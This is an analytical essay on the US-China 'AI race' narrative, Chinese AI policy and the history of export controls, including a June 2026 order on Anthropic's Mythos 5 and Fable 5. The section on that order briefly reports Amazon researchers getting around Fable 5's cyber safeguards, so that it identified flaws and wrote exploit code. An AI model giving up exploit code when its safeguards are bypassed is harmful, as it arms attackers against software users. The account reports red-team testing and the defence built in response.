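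The keyword search also seems to have missed many articles that contained the frame. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes software trained to find the frame automatically, using articles that human readers had marked for CSET. In a sample of 9,984 AI articles from the same news database, the readers found the frame in 649, or 6.5 per cent, nearly five times the rate from the keyword search. Two readers agreed on 97 per cent of articles and 87 per cent of paragraphs. However, the readers marked only about 7 per cent of paragraphs, and two people who each marked 7 per cent at random would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87 per cent. If the published figure is the plain share of matching answers, the readers could tell whether an article contained the frame, but they agreed on which paragraphs contained it about as often as they would by chance.

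### Senate hearings and racial fear

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, closely analyzed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators repeated: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in accordance with American values. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and the head of a company that detects faked videos warned senators against copying Chinese regulation.

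Leach concludes that industry introduced this theme and senators then adopted it, but the quotations about China do not support this order. Dally spoke at the third hearing and the other executive at the fifth, while Senator Chris Coons had already said at the first that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. He may have heard the argument from companies elsewhere, or reached it on his own. Leach also coded the passages alone and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how typical the quotations are.

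Kerry McInerney explains the idea of an AI arms race by racial fear rather than by profit or strategy. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2024, draws on Asian American studies to argue this, and compares alarm about Chinese AI with earlier alarm about Japanese cars. Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so the danger from a hostile army cannot explain the fear of the 1980s. But Americans were at least as alarmed when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so a technology panic does not require racial fear. Racial fear may still affect which rivals Americans suspect and how quickly they believe the worst.

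In a 2025 review of the literature on an "AI cold war," He and Heeks found that the idea comes largely from officials and policy experts who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics in that literature object that the idea exaggerates Chinese abilities and serves technology companies and arms makers.

These methods can show who invokes China, when, and in support of what, but they cannot establish motive, because a worried executive and a cynical one may write the same sentence. Private statements are better evidence of motive. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with senior Biden officials "came back to China", and that the officials were blunter about it in private than in public. This suggests that they meant it, although officials who brief reporters expect their message to be published.

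People's own investments are harder to interpret. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now manages a reported $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to promote a huge construction programme, but someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would have made the same investments.

### What Beijing has published

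In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reason: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He thinks the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and that almost everyone who describes China as racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance has ties to the United States.

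Chinese policy documents give him considerable support. The government's main AI programme, AI+, dates from August 2025. It focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, it aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI+ continued Beijing's long-standing approach of asking what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

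Americans can misread the usual Chinese term for AGI, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that surpasses people. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that true AGI would need a body and would have to act in the physical world, in which case a larger language model is not obviously a step towards it.

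Published plans are limited evidence of intention, though, since a government that had decided to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to announce it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, therefore also consider China's actions, and note that neither China nor the United States has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. Transformer adds that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one national project. Some signs point the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technologies.

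### Money, chips and ambition

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to Kyle Chan in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The largest Chinese commitment in these sources is a Bank of China programme of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion). Even if the bank spent all of it in one year, that would be about a fifth of the four companies' total. Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

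Chan thinks Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and robots partly because they are short of chips and money, so this focus does not prove that China lacks ambition. A company that cannot buy 100,000 of the best chips will look for another way to compete, whatever it would have preferred. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad to train their models. They have stayed a few months behind the best American models with a fraction of the American computing power, which would be hard to do without trying.

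Beijing's own choices are better evidence of the government's views. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip and summoned the company to answer claims that its chips might contain hidden controls. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) interpreted this as part of a push for self-sufficiency. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would have had good reason to take every chip it could get. Beijing instead gave up computing power in the short term to build a domestic industry, which looks like preparation for decades of competition.

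Those who think Beijing wants to lead at the frontier can point to its 2017 plan, which aimed for world-leading AI theory and technology by 2030. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that policy has been consistent since then and is now "broadening" to include diffusion as well as development. Separately, a Hoover Institution paper describes both countries' militaries as seeking a disruptive or even decisive advantage through AI.

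Chinese companies compete with American ones to build the best models, and the two governments compete for technological strength in general. But there is little sign that Beijing has organised a national sprint to AGI in the belief that the first to reach it will dominate the world. China puts more emphasis on adopting AI, and it is unclear whether it is winning that contest. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

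If the American argument is that Beijing is planning to seize control of the world through AGI, the lack of such a plan is a serious objection. The lack of a plan matters less if the argument is only that very powerful AI would be dangerous in Beijing's hands, because a Chinese company might build it for commercial reasons and the government could then take it over.

### How talk of a race could start one

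Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing agrees that the United States and China compete but thinks that calling the competition a race makes both behave worse. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the label rewards speed over safety, makes sharing information politically risky and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile. Either government might then mistake an accidental AI failure for an attack. Xiao suggests starting with small steps, such as joint exercises and agreed terminology.

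Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans insist China is racing for superintelligence when it is not, China may feel compelled to start. A simplified version of British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson's arms race model shows how this could happen. Suppose each country spends 10 units on AI plus half of what it believes the other spends. If both are well informed, both settle at 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

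Suppose American officials wrongly come to believe that China spends 40. They raise their own spending to 30, and China responds by going from 20 to 25. The officials can now point to a real Chinese increase, though China still spends far less than they thought. If they then learn the true figure, both countries gradually return towards 20. But if each country added more than one unit for every unit the other added, every increase would provoke a larger one. The false belief therefore matters most when each government reacts strongly and cannot see what the other is doing. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which models such contests formally, notes that overestimating a rival can lead a developer to invest too much in capability and too little in safety. It also describes an opposite case, in which a developer learns that it is far behind and gives up, which reduces the danger.

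There is some evidence that American statements and rules affect Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. American chip controls also encouraged Chinese spending on chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which stricter American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

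American warnings of an AI race with China have been slow to bring one about. Americans had been giving them for eight years when Beijing issued AI+, one month after the Action Plan, and the programme still did not mention AGI. So far the pressure seems to have sped up China's effort to make its own chips without producing a declared race to superintelligence.

### Self-serving and correct

An argument can serve the person who makes it and still be true. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to warn senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, but within a few years the Chinese-owned app TikTok had become one of his company's main rivals. Xiao works at a Chinese state university, and a less competitive American policy would suit Beijing, so rejecting arguments because of self-interest would mean rejecting Xiao's as well as OpenAI's.

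A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. Suppose a company had a 95 per cent chance of warning that China is catching up if that were true, and a 90 per cent chance if it were false. A listener who began with even odds should move only to about 51 per cent after hearing the warning (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). The warning is almost no evidence either way, so the listener has to look at measurements instead.

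Those measurements support the companies' claim that Chinese models are close behind American ones. But Wang also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the American lead in computing power unless he meant only government or military spending.

Even a true claim about China may not justify the policy a company wants. The campaign against SB 1047 needed to show that safety tests would slow American companies enough for them to lose their lead. If tests delayed the release of every model by two weeks, and developers kept working in the meantime, the tests would cut a 93-day lead to 79 days but would not cut it further with each new model. Tests would "let China take the lead" only if they caused much longer delays or also held up the next model.

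## How today's case for controls differs from that of the 1990s

Opponents of the chip controls often compare them with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which Washington abandoned after years of complaints that it was giving markets away to foreign competitors. The comparison fits some parts of AI but not others, and most of the circumstances have changed since then.

| | 1990s | Today |
|---|---|---|
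| The rival | Japan, an ally, in computers; no single country in encryption | China, which Washington treats as an adversary |
| American standing | Ahead, but American rules might lose the lead | Well ahead in chips and narrowly in models, and China might overtake |
| What industry asked for | Fewer export controls | Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic wants to stop the sales |
| Foreign availability | The main argument against controls | Weak for the best chips, strong for open-weight models, which China itself publishes |
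| Ease of copying | Very easy for encryption; buyers could assemble computers from ordinary parts | Very easy for open weights, very hard for chips |
| What winning meant | Market share, which paid for research the armed forces needed | Lasting military and economic advantage |

In the 1990s, the countries that Washington didn't trust with American computers and encryption software were seldom the ones that competed to sell them. Officials worried about weapons laboratories in Russia and China, and about losing sales to companies in Japan or Germany. If Washington blocked a sale and an ally's company took it, an American company lost some revenue. Today China is both the distrusted customer and the competitor. A Chinese laboratory that can buy Nvidia chips can build better models to compete with OpenAI's, and one that can't becomes a customer of Huawei. Part of China's technology industry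 gains in either case, which helps explain why American companies now disagree about controls.

The larger change is in what people think the country could lose. In 1999 officials feared losing a few billion dollars in sales, and they could correct a mistake at the next review. People now fear a permanent disadvantage, and avoiding one would justify much larger costs. Suppose a control costs American companies $10 billion a year for five years and lowers the chance of a permanent Chinese advantage by one percentage point. The control is worth having if avoiding that outcome is worth at least $5 trillion ($50 billion ÷ 0.01). If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the figure rises to $50 trillion. Nobody knows how to measure that chance, so two people who agree on all the facts about chips and sales can still disagree about whether the control is worth having.

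### Open weights and published methods

Published methods and open-weight models are the parts of AI most like encryption. Once a company posts a model's weights, anyone can download them and no licensing rule can get them back, just as nobody could recall Philip Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and thinks this is why American agencies have imposed so few. The export control law of 2018 requires agencies to consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Bill Clinton's 1996 order had allowed officials to disregard the first factor for encryption. A control on open weights would now be hard to justify on that factor, because the best open-weight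 models are Chinese.

AI models still differ from encryption software in two ways. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while a large AI model needs expensive chips, and a company that serves millions of users needs many of them. Good encryption also stays useful for years, but a model that equals the best today will be six months behind in six months unless its owner improves it. The Soviet Union had this problem with chips. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the historian Chris Miller's argument that copying American designs condemned the country to stay behind, because the technology had moved on by the time engineers finished a copy. Chinese laboratories are in a better position because they make improvements of their own, but free copying alone would not let them catch up.

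### The Mythos order of June 2026

Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, so the owner can cut off their access at any time. The Commerce Department relied on this in June 2026, when it applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of those safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government acted after it learned of Amazon's report.

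The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the order to the press the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

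Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the order on Mythos, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure when the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

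The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, that access to Fable allows distillation, and replies that the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. The customer also argued that the models were informational material, which recalls Daniel Bernstein's free-speech case against the encryption rules.

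Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts the order with the administration's earlier insistence on leaving American models alone. It also notes that some people suspected the government's motive was to single out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

The order shows one important way the encryption analogy fails for closed models. Anthropic withdrew a product worldwide within hours, which no seller of encryption could have done in the 1990s. But telling foreigners from Americans was still difficult. Netscape had put weak encryption in its free browser for everyone because foreigners could download it. In June 2026 Americans, including those using Mythos to defend software, lost access to the models altogether.

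Foreign availability came up again when Anthropic tested other models. It found that several, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's technique had obtained. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Foreign availability was therefore a good reason to restore Fable, but it did little to justify giving everyone Mythos.

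### Chips cannot be copied

The analogy with encryption is weakest for advanced chips. Anyone abroad could copy an encryption program, but smuggling a chip provides only that one chip, and few factories can make more.

The 1990s export controls on computers are a closer precedent for today's chip controls than those on encryption. They limited computer performance, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Clustering and faster chips defeated those limits, and James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, treats them as a warning for the chip controls. Both problems have returned, but the controls now reach further down the supply chain, to the processors themselves and the machines that make them.

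Chinese companies can still work around the controls by using more of the slower chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote an AI specialist's estimate that a job needing 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips might take 3,000 or more of the slower H800s, which Nvidia made for China before the 2023 rule. They take this as a sign that China can adapt. Someone who expects computing power to decide the contest could see the same estimate as evidence that the controls worked, since tripling a rival's chip needs is a large effect.

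### What CoCom achieved

The longest test of controls on a rival's technology was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Through it, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed from 1949 to 1994 on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno, who teach government at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging for supporters of the present controls.

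The list of controlled technologies grows because military and civilian technology are hard to separate, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington urged its allies to tighten restrictions even on personal computers. The Biden administration likewise began with a "small yard" of restricted technologies and kept adding to it. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips use. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard".

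But controls can also shrink. Clinton's officials repeatedly raised the computer limits, and Donald Trump approved sales of the H200. Lind and Mastanduno themselves note that Trump allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. The lists seem to grow when security agencies and Congress have more influence, and to shrink when sellers or trade negotiators do.

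**The target gets the technology anyway.** By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal Western technology. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its planned economy could not use what it obtained. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Chinese companies have had no such trouble using the technology for solar panels, batteries or telephones.

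In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry look at much the same history and conclude that CoCom "worked" despite its leaks. Soviet archives show a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often bidding against one another. Central planning caused much of that waste, but the controls made the computers scarce. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that the two causes are hard to separate. They cite the Pentagon official who ran the controls, who estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

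Whether a few years' delay counts as success depends on how long the contest lasts. Lind and Mastanduno expect the rivalry with China to go on for decades while the controls steadily weaken, and over that time such a delay achieves little. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei thought that AI might become decisive within a few years, in which case the same delay could be enough.

In the early 1980s, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to go ahead. Krige and Daniels, two historians of export controls, quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" and suggested that the United States was using security as an excuse to keep its companies ahead of Western competitors. The allies had little to lose then, since the Soviet bloc accounted for at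 most 10 per cent of their trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals.

The United States and its allies also no longer share a common list of controlled exports. Washington negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. This is Lind and Mastanduno's strongest point about controls that depend on Dutch and Japanese machine makers. It matters less for Nvidia's chips, which are American designs that Washington can restrict by itself.

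### Whether controls create competitors

Lewis goes further and argues that controls have repeatedly built up the foreign industries they were meant to hold back. When the United States refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkey developed its own and now exports them. When the United States restricted satellite exports in the late 1990s, European governments subsidised new component makers to replace American suppliers. Foreign sellers advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to American arms-export rules.

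Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, and they blame the controls. Some of that fall might have happened anyway because Europe was subsidizing its own industry, but those subsidies were partly a response to the American rules.

Lewis's account of encryption is less convincing. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington removed the restrictions. Companies such as Brokat did win niches, but the government's 1995 study had found that the controls had little effect on sales of general-purpose American programs. The controls might well have created larger competitors if they had lasted another ten years, but they did not, so encryption cannot settle the question for chips.

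For chips, the usual reply to Lewis is that China wanted its own industry long before the controls. FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, quotes the Made in China 2025 plan, which called for breakthroughs in core chips seven years before the October 2022 rule (FDD 2025). CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. That comparison is hard to interpret because Washington tends to restrict the most advanced products, in which progress would be slowest anyway.

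Another CSIS paper, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, supports Lewis, citing a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But their market share can rise just because imports fall. If China used to buy 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and now buys 30 of each, the domestic share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, even though domestic production has grown by only half and China is getting 40 per cent fewer new chips overall.

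The two positions are compatible, since the controls could have sped up an effort that Beijing had already begun. How good the industry will become is still uncertain. Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore told DW, the German broadcaster, that China was "nowhere near" self-sufficiency. European satellite makers needed only a few years and some subsidies to replace American parts, but replacing the whole chain of companies behind an advanced chip is much harder.

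### The case for selling since 1999

Krige and Daniels, writing in early 2023, saw less of a break with the past than most commentators. By the 1970s, they write, the main aim of American export controls was to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily important technology. Japan's success in the 1980s persuaded officials that military power also required commercial strength. In 1999 William Reinsch, who helped run the controls for Clinton, warned that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry". Krige and Daniels think that Biden pushed this old philosophy to its limits. They also call China's policy of joining civilian and military technology a mirror image of American policy. Lind and Mastanduno point out, however, that Chinese companies must hand over information when the Communist Party demands it.

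Clinton's officials let China buy faster computers because they believed commercial strength was important, but the same belief led Biden's officials to withhold the best chips.

The case for selling chips to China lost in 2022 but returned within three months. In January 2023, CNAS (2023) published an argument that the new controls were a mistake because they gave up long-term leverage over Chinese AI. If China stayed dependent on American chips, Washington could cut off the supply when necessary. Jensen Huang and David Sacks later made a similar case to Trump. The 1999 argument for selling was mostly about revenue, and the main addition since then is the hope of gaining power over the buyer.

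In 1999 the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon all backed the case for selling to China, but by November 2026 the government was divided on it. China has also become a less willing buyer. In 1999 it used American chips even in the fast computers it built itself, but CSIS notes that its government now tells companies to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary".
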